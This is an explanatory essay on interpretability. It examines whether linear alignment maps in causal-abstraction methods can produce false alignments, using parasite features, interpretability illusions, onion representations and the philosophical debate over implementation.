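If φ⁻¹ can carry out part of an algorithm, a high score may be due to the map rather than the network. Most researchers already limit the map to rotations or other invertible linear maps. The vacuity proof needs a map that can send each combination of source and base to an activation vector of our choice, which a linear map can't do. But the restriction is good only if networks store their variables linearly, and sufficient only if no linear map can make a network appear to encode a variable it doesn't, and there is evidence against both conditions.

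### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual justification for linear maps is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. If so, an activation vector is roughly a sum x₁a₁ + x₂a₂ + …, where aᵢ is the direction for feature i and xᵢ is the feature's strength. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) splits the historical version of the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that each representation lies along a line, and the second is that a model's state is a sparse sum of such representations, with only a few active at once.

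Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, distinguish a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks encode some concepts linearly, from a strong version, that they encode all concepts linearly. They see ample evidence for linear encoding, but only the strong version would justify ruling out non-linear maps in advance.

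*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility. In linear representation, the network stores feature i along a vector aᵢ. In linear accessibility, the next layer can recover the feature's strength by taking the inner product of the layer's activations with a probe vector bᵢ, which need not equal aᵢ. If few features are active at once, a layer can store a number of features exponential in its number of neurons, and later layers can still read them easily. An alignment map has only as many coordinates as the layer has neurons, so it can't give each of these features its own coordinate.

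### Symbols stored at different scales

Csordás and colleagues found a counterexample to the strong version in gated recurrent units, or GRUs. These networks read a sequence one item at a time and update a single hidden vector, with gates that control how much of each new item enters. The networks had to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. Networks of every size learned the task, with accuracy between 95% and 100%.

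The researchers first used distributed alignment search to look for a separate linear subspace for each position in the sequence. They then tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols. Finally, they tried an intervention that assumes the network distinguishes positions by scale:

| Hidden units | One subspace per position | One subspace per pair | Scale-based intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
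| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

In the small networks, all the gates close gradually over the sequence, so each symbol enters the hidden vector at a smaller scale than the one before. In a simplified example, the hidden vector is e(first) + 0.1 e(second) + 0.01 e(third), where e(b) is the vector for symbol b. The output layer picks the strongest symbol, which is the first. The network then receives this symbol as its next input and removes it from the hidden vector, leaving the second as the strongest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

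No linear map can give each position its own coordinates here. Changing the first symbol from b to c adds e(c) − e(b) to the hidden vector, and making the same change in the second position adds a tenth of that difference. So any linear coordinate that changes in one case also changes in the other.

The search could have failed even if the subspaces existed, so the researchers ran a control. They trained equally small networks that did not receive their own outputs as inputs, and the linear search succeeded on those. They also trained an ordinary non-linear probe to read the whole sequence from the hidden vector at once, and it failed too. So allowing non-linear maps may not help unless the map has roughly the right form.

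A high score for the scale-based intervention does not show that a network distinguishes positions only by scale. In the last column of the table, the intervention scored 94% on the largest networks, which do have a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suspect it can imitate the way those networks' gates close.

The counterexample comes from small GRUs, and Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers. They point out that large language models also have to fit many features into relatively few dimensions, so similar representations might arise in them.

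### Circles and helices

Linear maps can handle some curved representations. Suppose a network placed the seven days of the week around a circle. The circle lies in a plane, so a rotation could assign the plane's two coordinates to the variable "day", and copying both would replace one day with another. Copying only one would not work, because with the base at (0, 1) and the source at (1, 0), copying the first coordinate gives (1, 1), which is not on the circle.

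Such a feature is multidimensional but still linear in the sense that matters for alignment maps. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* challenges only the claim that features are one-dimensional. An earlier version, titled "Not all language model features are linear", prompted a debate about this distinction.

Sutter and colleagues' *Parasite Features* cites Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that numbers in language models lie on a helix as evidence of non-linear encoding. But a helix combines a circle with a straight line, so it needs only three coordinates, and a linear map with a large enough block could still copy a number's whole position. We would need a non-linear map only if we wanted to change part of what the curve encodes while keeping the rest. For example, if a network stored the day as an angle and its confidence as the distance from the centre, replacing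 the day while keeping the confidence would require polar coordinates.

The question was still open in late 2026. *Parasite Features* cites several papers from that year as further evidence that networks may go beyond the linear hypothesis, including work on curved sets of representations called concept manifolds. Sutter and colleagues recommend trying more flexible maps when simple ones fail, although most of their paper is about how linear maps can mislead.

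### How a linear map creates a parasite feature

When φ is linear, copying one latent coordinate from a source to a base has a simple effect on the activations:

h′ = h_b + (r · (h_s − h_b)) w

Here h_b and h_s are the base and source activations. The map φ reads the difference between them along r and writes it back along w. It is invertible only if r · w = 1, but the network need not connect the two directions in any way.

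To illustrate the danger, Sutter and colleagues imagine a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are". They add a neuron that records the gender of the sentence's subject, with −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine, and has no outgoing connections. In verification terms, the neuron is a sound auxiliary variable because adding it leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

Let the pair (g, n) represent each subject, where g is the activation of the gender neuron and n is the activation that decides the verb. The verb is plural if n is positive and singular if n is negative. All our subjects are singular, so "the man" is (−1, −1) and "the woman" is (1, −1). Let φ be the linear map φ(g, n) = (g, n − g).

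- φ turns "the man" into (−1, 0) and "the woman" into (1, −2).
- Copying the first coordinate from the woman to the man gives (1, 0).
- φ⁻¹ turns (1, 0) into the activations (1, 1). Since n is now positive, the model continues "The man" with "are".

Gender now seems to control the verb, although nothing in the model uses the gender neuron's value. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It combines a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs, with an unrelated steering direction, which changes the output.

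### The theorem

Their theorem concerns an algorithm with one true-or-false variable and makes three assumptions about a layer of the network:

1. **Steering.** There is a unit vector s and a threshold δ such that the network gives the output for "true" whenever h · s > δ, and the output for "false" whenever h · s < −δ.
2. **Discrimination.** There is a unit vector d and a margin m such that h · d > m for every input on which the variable is true, and h · d < −m for every input on which it is false.
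3. **Separation.** The vectors d and s are not parallel, and gap/spread > (max + δ)/(2m). "Gap" is the smallest distance between the steering value of any natural state and a threshold, "max" is the largest absolute steering value, and "spread" is the largest difference along d between two inputs of the same class.

Under these assumptions, some invertible linear map aligns the network with the algorithm. To prove this, we let the map read along d and write along a vector w whose component along s is a number k. If source and base belong to different classes, they differ by more than 2m along d, so the intervention moves the state by more than 2mk along s. The state then crosses the far threshold if 2mk is at least max + δ. If source and base belong to the same class, the state moves by at most k times the spread, and this product must be less than the gap. So k must be at least (max + δ)/(2m)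 and less than gap/spread, and the third assumption guarantees that such a k exists. We can find a suitable w because d and s are not parallel.

The proof also relies on an assumption missing from the theorem, that the network's outputs match the algorithm's when nobody intervenes. The vacuity theorem includes this assumption. For inputs of the same class, the proof shows only that the network's output stays the same, which is correct only if the network already gave the algorithm's answer. In the example above, copying gender from "the woman" to itself changes nothing, so the model still outputs "is", while the algorithm outputs "are".

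Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. A rotation reads and writes along the same direction, so it can't amplify a weak signal. In our example, no rotation can raise the man's n above 0 by copying one coordinate. If the gender neuron took the values −2 and 2, a 45-degree rotation would raise n to 1 and produce the same false result.

### Gender, verbs and carrying the one

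Sutter and colleagues looked for parasite features in trained language models by intervening in the residual stream, the running total to which each transformer layer adds its output. They compared rotations with a slightly larger class of maps, which rotate the activations and then apply an invertible linear map to two coordinates. With both classes, they replaced a single coordinate.

The first experiment used Pythia-1B and singular subjects such as "The man next to the counter". The supposed algorithm gives masculine subjects a singular verb and feminine subjects a plural one, a rule no competent model of English would follow. Training used 400 pairs of sentences, and testing used 50 others. The larger class of maps shifted the verb strongly in many layers, while rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect. When both subjects in a pair had the same gender, training rewarded leaving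 the verb unchanged, so the experiment did not test the strict algorithm on every pair.

The larger class's advantage over rotations depended on the model. In Qwen2-1.5B, the larger class multiplied the odds of the intended verb by about 17 at the best layer (a log-odds change of 2.83), while rotations multiplied them by about 8 (2.03). In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did at least as well as the larger class, scoring 2.53 against 2.46, so using only rotations would not have prevented the false result in that model.

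The second experiment tested an algorithm that a researcher might seriously propose. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a natural hypothesis is that it computes a variable for whether to carry a one. Suppose the base is 27 + 64 = 91, which has a carry, and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which has none. Replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the base's answer from 91 to 81. A 2025 benchmark had included this variable as a plausible one, but rotations failed to find it. The larger class of maps succeeded, and worked best at layer 20.

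To test whether the model used the two-dimensional plane identified with the map, Sutter and colleagues removed that plane from the activations and let the model continue. Its accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% normally. Removing random planes gave an average of 99.12%, with a spread of 0.13 points over ten trials, so the identified plane may matter slightly more than a random one. But if the digits are random, 45% of additions involve a carry, so removing the only record of the carry should reduce accuracy much more. The researchers acknowledge that language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so the test is not conclusive.

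In a further check, which seems more convincing, they trained maps to make the same carry information change the answer by n instead of 10. Accuracy was at least 96.6% for every n from 1 to 9. No ordinary method of addition adds 3 to a sum because of a carry, so the success with 10 is not good evidence that the model carries in this way. The model may still have a carry variable, perhaps in a non-linear form.

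Testing these maps on new inputs doesn't expose them, because they follow a simple rule instead of a list of cases. In another experiment with Llama, whether a review was about food or entertainment controlled whether the model called it positive or negative. The intervention multiplied the odds of the intended word by about 37 on average, even though all the nouns and adjectives were new.

### Looking at the plane

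The larger class of maps has two coordinates, so its effects can also be plotted on a plane. Sutter and colleagues moved test prompts to points throughout this plane and recorded how the output changed. In both parasitic cases, the two classes of prompts were separated along one diagonal, while the output changed along the perpendicular one. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the prompts already lay in the regions that produced their own outputs.

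Orthogonality is a reason to suspect that a feature is parasitic, but it does not settle the question. The theorem allows parasite features whose two directions are not perpendicular. Conversely, a network could store the carry in one direction and have a later layer use it to change the answer along a perpendicular direction. The two would look unrelated in the earlier layer, even though the network connects them. Removing the plane or moving the state along the discriminative direction alone could help detect such a connection.

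The definition has a similar weakness. It requires the two directions to be "causally independent", which Sutter and colleagues do not define formally. They suggest it is enough that the concepts are unrelated in the training data, or that moving along the discriminative direction does not affect the boundary for steering. The first criterion works well for gender and verb number, but for a variable such as the carry, we are trying to find out whether the model connects the concepts.

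### The dispute over interpretability illusions

A narrower version of the problem had already caused a dispute. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described an "interpretability illusion" that can arise when a subspace combines a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but can't affect the output, with a dormant one, which could affect the output but normally stays constant.

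Their toy network turns an input x into the hidden vector (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The output is therefore x and normally comes from the third unit. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, replacing the base's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the source's changes the hidden vector from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, so the intervention succeeds without changing the third unit.

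They found something similar in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object identification task. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the names, once in an MLP layer (a block of neurons inside the transformer) and once in the residual stream. The MLP layer has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity have no effect on the layer's output. The table shows the average fall in the model's preference for the correct name. A fall of more than 100% means that the intervention reverses the preference on average.

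| Location | Direction found | Without its disconnected part | Whole component replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "disconnected" means disconnected from three attention heads known to matter for the task. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the MLP direction was illusory but the residual-stream direction was not. They recommended searching in the residual stream and checking results by other means.

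Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that a network's real representations will often overlap with directions that don't affect later layers, so such overlap is just a fact about geometry. They also noted that the MLP intervention changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, which they interpreted as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components might contribute to the answer, so a component that consistently shifts the preference by almost half is still significant.

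The reply's main technical argument is that the test also rejects the third unit of the toy network, which everyone accepts as genuine. With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, removing the disconnected part of that direction reduces the output after the intervention from 5 to 1.8. But this calculation leaves the remaining vector shorter than length 1, whereas Makelov and colleagues test the whole line that the vector spans, which requires rescaling it. The output is then 5 again. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the difference larger, but here it disappears. The suspect direction (1, 1, 0) also passes the rescaled test, because only one line of hidden directions affects the toy network's single output. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, so the evidence from GPT-2 matters more.

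Parasite features do not require a disconnected direction. The discriminative direction may encode something the model uses for another purpose, and the steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore treat the earlier illusions as a special case. They found their parasites in the residual stream, so working there does not rule them out.

### Several algorithms in one small network

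Even without rotations, a network can match more than one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues assigned an algorithm's variables directly to groups of neurons, in networks small enough to try every possible group. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

A search for mappings covered two algorithms. The first computes "A or B" and "not both A and B", then checks whether both results are true. The second computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then checks whether either result is true. The search found 159 mappings with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

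They then repeated the search with other logic functions and network sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of mappings, but only up to about four functions.

These totals count an algorithm once for each group of neurons it fits, so they overstate how many different algorithms match. The tasks also have only four distinct inputs apart from noise, which makes the tests fairly easy to pass. Still, the two algorithms for "exclusive or" compute different intermediate values, and a perfect score is not enough to tell them apart. Méloux and colleagues note that this need not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. They think the dispute between Makelov's and Wu's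 teams was partly about whether explanations have any purpose beyond prediction and control.

### What linearity prevents

An intervention through a linear map always produces h_b + P(h_s − h_b), where P is a fixed matrix. The map can only add a term from the source to a term from the base, as in the third layer of the hierarchical equality network. Any comparison between the two has to happen in the network's later layers.

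Restricting alignment maps to linear ones rules out some false alignments. No rotation or other linear map can fit the rival algorithm "equal and p" to the small network for "p and q". With (1, 0) as the base, the rival predicts True for the sources (0, 0) and (1, 1), so their patched sums must each exceed the threshold of 1.8 and total more than 3.6. It predicts False for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so those sums must total at most 3.6. But the network's activations are a rotated copy of p and q, so under any linear map the two totals are equal.

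The linear map P can still take information from one direction and add it to another, even if the network never does so. A rotation restricts this by making the map read and write in the same subspace, but that subspace can contain a mixture of two unrelated directions. A linear map can therefore add a missing connection between information the network already represents and an output it can already produce, although it can't compute a missing variable from the source and base.

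## Other conditions proposed for alignment maps

Linear maps can join two unrelated directions, and some networks store variables in ways that no linear map can separate. Researchers have therefore proposed conditions besides linearity to tell good alignment maps from bad ones. We can judge each condition by whether it blocks the lookup construction behind the vacuity theorem, whether we can check it without consulting the algorithm under test, and whether it also rejects maps for variables that networks actually use.

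### Limits on complexity

Interpretability researchers had already argued about complexity in connection with probes. A probe is a classifier trained to predict some variable, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's hidden states. A powerful probe may succeed because it has memorised or worked out the answer itself. Sutter and colleagues see the same problem in alignment maps, and they list several remedies from the earlier debate:

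- John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe does almost as well as it did on the real labels, its success is weak evidence about the network.
- In 2020, Tiago Pimentel, who later co-wrote both papers by Sutter and colleagues, and others suggested measuring the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity.
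- Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring description length, also in 2020. This is roughly the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, including the cost of the probe.

A control task would reveal the flaw in the unrestricted map in the small "p and q" network. If we picked one of the 4,096 output patterns at random and fit a map to it, the map would always score 100%. But a plausible rival algorithm is a better control than a random pattern, because a class of maps may fail on arbitrary patterns and still fit two sensible algorithms equally well, as the RevNets did with And-Or and And-Or-And.

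Trade-off curves don't settle which algorithm to prefer either. In the networks trained only to give correct answers, the curves for And-Or and And-Or-And cross, so the preferred algorithm depends on the level of complexity at which we compare them. We would need some other reason to choose that level.

A limit on the alignment map's description length blocks the construction only if it is too tight for the map to identify the inputs and run the algorithm. A lookup table for millions of inputs is very long, but a short program can generate it. The program reads the source and base from the latent coordinates, runs the algorithm to find the predicted output, and returns activations that produce this output. Its length depends on how hard it is to identify the inputs and run the algorithm, and hardly at all on the number of inputs. For an algorithm as simple as "p and q", the limit would have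 to be very tight.

Anyone can check whether a map stays within a fixed complexity limit without knowing the target algorithm, but the limit still has to be chosen. The results for language models don't show at what point a more complex map stops revealing the computation and starts performing it. To justify a limit, we would have to know how networks encode information, which is what alignment maps were supposed to help us find out. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case.

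A tight limit on the map's complexity would also exclude the onion representations in small recurrent networks. The scale-based intervention that worked on these representations is easy to describe, but an ordinary non-linear probe could not decode them. How complex a map seems therefore depends on the building blocks we allow.

### Inputs that played no part in the fitting

Sutter and colleagues also say that generalisation should play a crucial role, and their maps for random language models failed on unseen names. But this condition applies to the search for a map more than to the map itself. The map in the vacuity proof covers every possible input, so if it were found, it would pass every test on new inputs.

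In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues write that Sutter's team had striking difficulty finding suitable maps, even with multi-layered reversible networks (RevNets). This is true of the algorithm that copies the first item, but the RevNets fitted the other two algorithms well, even on new inputs. We therefore can't rely on bad maps being hard to learn.

Geiger and colleagues instead use generalisation as a condition on explanation. They are inclined to accept their definition of implementation whatever class of translations we permit, but they hold that a good explanation should help us predict what the system will do in situations we haven't observed, including after further training.

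Suppose a child can solve hierarchical equality tasks with shapes and faces. If we think the child compares the two pairs separately and then compares the results, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too, provided the child can tell up from down. If the child fails, the state we identified as representing sameness does so at best within some limited domain.

Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study of language models in which Jing Huang and others used only linear translations. Huang's team found that locating an algorithm's variables helps predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task. One task is to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and a variant might give the price in Turkish lira. Roughly, the model succeeds when it applies its existing algorithm to the new input.

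This is a better test than trying new interventions, because the researcher predicts an answer that the network gives on its own, which φ⁻¹ can't change. A map therefore can't improve its predictions by computing part of the algorithm in φ⁻¹. It could still predict well for the wrong reason, for instance by detecting early signs of the network's answer instead of the variable we named.

Requiring an alignment map to generalise broadly would rule out some correct explanations. A network may use one method for dollars and another for lira, and a map that captures only the first method still correctly describes how the network handles dollars.

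### Two inputs that always agree

A narrow range of inputs can also hide a mistake about causes. Suppose a network has inputs x₁ and x₂, a hidden unit h that copies x₁, and an output y that copies h, and we run it only on (0, 0) and (1, 1). The proposed algorithm is a chain in which Y₁ determines Y₂, and Y₂ determines Y₃.

We now make the wrong choice and match Y₁ to x₂. We match Y₂ to h and Y₃ to y. Setting Y₂ in the algorithm corresponds to setting h in the network. The table gives the values of Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃, first translated from the network and then computed by the algorithm.

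| Input | Intervention | Translated from network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0, 0) | set Y₂ to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | none | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | set Y₂ to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 0) | none | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The first four rows agree, so the algorithm is a valid abstraction on the two permitted inputs. But in the algorithm x₂ causes the output, and the last row shows that this is wrong, since the network never uses x₂.

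Limiting the map's complexity or requiring it to be linear would not have helped, since this map only relabels variables. Adding (1, 0) to the permitted inputs works here, but for any finite set of tests we can write down a second network that passes all of them and behaves differently on another input. To rule out such networks, we have to assume something about how the network treats untested inputs.

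We could instead restrict the explanation to inputs where x₁ = x₂. All its predictions would then be correct, but x₂ still wouldn't be the cause. The explanation was already wrong on (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the input (1, 0) only made this visible.

### Staying close to natural states

The lookup map for "p and q" sends the network to (32, 0), far from any state that it reaches on its own. One could therefore require interventions to end in natural states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Satchel Grant and colleagues, shows that ordinary methods often violate this condition. They proved that copying single coordinates between enough pairs of states will produce some states outside the natural region, unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. The complete grid that the four states of the "p and q" network had to form is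 the discrete version of such a box. They also found that three popular kinds of intervention, including a variant of distributed alignment search, produce states that diverge from the natural ones in practice.

Grant and colleagues call some divergence harmless. For example, if the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then adding v to the activations does not change the layer's overall result. This divergence is harmless at least for claims about that result, though it may still matter to a claim about the individual multiplications. In slides on the work, they contrast claiming to have found *a* pathway that does something with claiming to have found *the* pathway that does it. An unnatural intervention is a bigger problem for the second claim.

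Divergence is pernicious when it activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. In their example, a layer with activations h₁ to h₄ feeds three units:

- u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if the sum of the three units is positive. Inputs of class A produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), which activate u₁ and u₂ respectively. Inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate none of the units.

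A common way to turn B into A is to add the difference between the class averages, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network answers "A", but the only active unit is u₃, which no natural state activates. The second B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), and the network also answers "A", this time through a normal pathway, by activating u₁. Someone who looked only at the answers would miss this difference.

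To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues use a *counterfactual latent loss*, an extra penalty during the training of the map. For each intervention, they collect natural states in which the algorithm's variables have the values that the intervention is supposed to produce. They average these states into a target vector c. If ĥ is the patched state, the penalty is

½‖ĥ − c‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, c),

so it falls as ĥ gets closer to c and points in a more similar direction.

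They tried the loss on a language model with 7 billion parameters. With a small weight on the penalty, divergence fell and IIA stayed as high as before. In a second experiment, they trained a small classifier on artificial activation vectors and compared maps trained only on outputs with maps trained only on a version of the new loss. They measured divergence by earth mover's distance, the average distance the points in one cloud must move to turn it into the other. The maps trained on outputs had a divergence of 0.032 and an IIA of 99.7%, while those trained on the new loss had a divergence of 0.007 and an IIA of 99.9%. The new loss also gave better results on classes not used to train the map. Across these runs, divergence in training explained 73% of the variance in IIA on the new classes.

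These are useful improvements, but Grant and colleagues warn that less divergence doesn't guarantee the absence of hidden pathways. Their own example also shows that the target vector, an average of natural states, may not be natural or even belong to the right class. The average of the two class A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which activates none of the three units, so the network does not answer "A".

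Requiring patched states to stay near natural ones does not block the vacuity theorem, because the lookup construction works with any allowed distance above zero. Requiring every patched state to equal a natural one exactly would leave only eight of the 4,096 patterns for "p and q", but few maps for real networks could pass that test, so in practice some distance has to be allowed.

The proof may use any activations that give the predicted output. The natural state (0.60, 1.28) gives True with a small margin, so we can replace (32, 0) with (0.60, 1.29) and continue with (0.60, 1.30), (0.60, 1.31) and so on for the other combinations that should give True. For False, we can use (0, 0.01), (0, 0.02) and so on, next to the natural state (0, 0). We need at most twelve vectors for each output, so they all lie within 0.13 of a natural state, whereas the natural states are at least 1 apart. With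 these vectors, all 4,096 patterns are possible again.

The same trick works for larger networks if the network naturally gives every output that the algorithm predicts, with some margin. Comparing whole distributions is stricter because it also counts how often the patched states fall in each region, but the rival algorithm "equal and p" could still pass. It predicts True for a quarter of all interchanges, and the network naturally outputs True on a quarter of its inputs. Requiring patched states to be near natural ones can therefore exclude lookup maps only if there is also a limit on how sharply the map may bend the space.

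We can check nearness without using the algorithm. The counterfactual latent loss depends on the algorithm, because the algorithm's variables determine which states go into each average, but those states come from the network's ordinary runs, so φ can't alter them.

Both checks can miss parasite features. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues explain that the patched state may be one the model visits naturally, "just not from these inputs". In the gender neuron example, copying gender from "the woman" to "the man" produced the activations (1, 1), meaning feminine and plural, which is exactly the state for "the women". This state looks suspicious if our collection of natural states contains only singular subjects, but the divergence is zero if the collection contains plural ones.

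The condition may also reject good maps. One proposed algorithm for two-digit addition stores the sum of the ones digits and, separately, whether to carry. For 27 + 64, the ones digits sum to 11 and there is a carry. If a network really stored both variables, removing the carry while leaving the sum at 11 would be a sensible test of the algorithm. But no addition problem produces that combination, so there would be no natural state for the intervention to match.

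### Constraints from other theories

A different approach restricts which variables researchers may propose. In *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Salhan and Voudouris argue that without such constraints, interpretability may turn into a search over arbitrary mappings. For language models, they want the candidate variables to come from rules that linguists have already described.

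One of their examples is Turkish nasal assimilation, in which *n* becomes *ŋ* (the sound at the end of "sing") before *g*. The sequence *sen* + *ge* becomes *seŋge*, but *sen* + *de* remains *sende*. If a model has an internal feature for this rule, turning it off should produce *senge*, and turning it on where it doesn't belong should produce *seŋde*. Both the variable and the predictions thus come from linguistic theory, before anyone looks at the network.

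Requiring an established theory to support the algorithm would have ruled out the one in which a subject's gender decides whether its verb is plural, since no rule of English connects the two. But this requirement applies only to the algorithm and doesn't constrain φ any further. Even if linguistic theory supports a variable, a lookup map can produce *senge* and *seŋde* in a network that has no such rule. Established theories can also support several rival variables, or a variable that the network doesn't use. For example, carrying the one is a well-established rule of arithmetic, but the carry feature in Llama still appeared to be parasitic.

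The constraint would also exclude any method a network has learned that people don't already know. For example, if a model handles Turkish suffixes in a way no linguist has described, we could never propose the right variables.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks share an interpretation, whatever it may be, without proposing an algorithm. They produce variants of each network by changing components that play no part in the task, and measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's hidden states into another's. They count the two networks as equivalent if one resembles the other as closely as it resembles its own variants.

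They tested this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and generated 100 networks for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the networks for different sorting methods scored 0.43 with one another on average, but only 0.01 with the counting networks. Networks that used the same solution scored significantly higher.

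No algorithm supplies labels here, so no φ can learn to imitate one, but the method doesn't identify the shared algorithm. To identify it, one could compare a trained network with one built to run a known algorithm, as Sun and Toneva did with their hand-written solutions. But two networks may run the same algorithm and encode its variables differently. The small recurrent networks that stored symbols at different scales and the large ones that used separate subspaces might well fail a comparison based on linear transformations.

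### Putnam's rock and Chalmers's reply

Philosophers have discussed conditions on mappings since Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton (a machine with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them). Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument using a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can label its states during the seven minutes s₁ to s₇. We then define A as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". Under this mapping, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the automaton requires.

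Many people object that such states are unnatural. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection, because he doubts that there is an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it. A similar doubt applies to limits on the complexity of alignment maps.

His own objection is that implementation requires more than a matching sequence of events. If the system were in a state that counts as A, it would have to move to one that counts as B, even under slightly different conditions. The same must hold for transitions that never occur in the actual run. Nothing guarantees that Putnam's rock meets these requirements.

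Chalmers then shows that even these demands are easy to meet. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. We write [i, j] for clock state i and dial position j. With the dial at 1, we map [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1] and so on to the automaton's states in the order of its actual run. If some state C never occurs in that run, we map [1, 2] to C and continue from there with the dial at 2. If somebody had set the dial to 2, the rock would have gone through the states that follow C. Every transition now holds reliably, including those that don't occur in the actual run.

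The dial identifies a run and the clock identifies a moment in it, so the mapping can look up the corresponding state. The completeness proof for refinement mappings used the same pair, with a constant σ to identify the run and a counter h to give the position in it.

Geiger and colleagues describe Chalmers's eventual solution as using automata whose states have several components. The physical system must divide into corresponding parts, and the causal relations among the parts must mirror those among the components, a structure that a rock with a clock and a dial lacks. The philosopher Shagrir has since asked whether any theory of implementation, including Chalmers's, can prevent one system from implementing several automata at once.

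The vacuity theorem suggests that Chalmers's additional demands are not enough if we may choose the mapping freely. The lookup map gives each of the algorithm's variables its own latent coordinates, so there is a part for every component. Intervening on those coordinates changes the network's output, so the relation is causal. The result is correct for every permitted interchange, including those that produce states the network would never reach on its own, so the required counterfactuals also hold. Yet one network can meet all these demands for two algorithms with different inner variables.

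The theorem is narrower than Putnam's argument because it applies only to networks that already give the algorithm's answers. It therefore does not apply to a rock, which does not solve hierarchical equality. It is also limited to values that some run produces, whereas Chalmers wanted transitions to hold however the system came to be in a state.

One could reply that Chalmers meant physical parts, which latent coordinates are not. If the parts must be neurons, φ must be the identity map and the lookup construction is impossible. But this requirement also excludes many cases we wanted to keep, such as the trained network in which a rotation found *L* and *R* but a search over groups of neurons did not.
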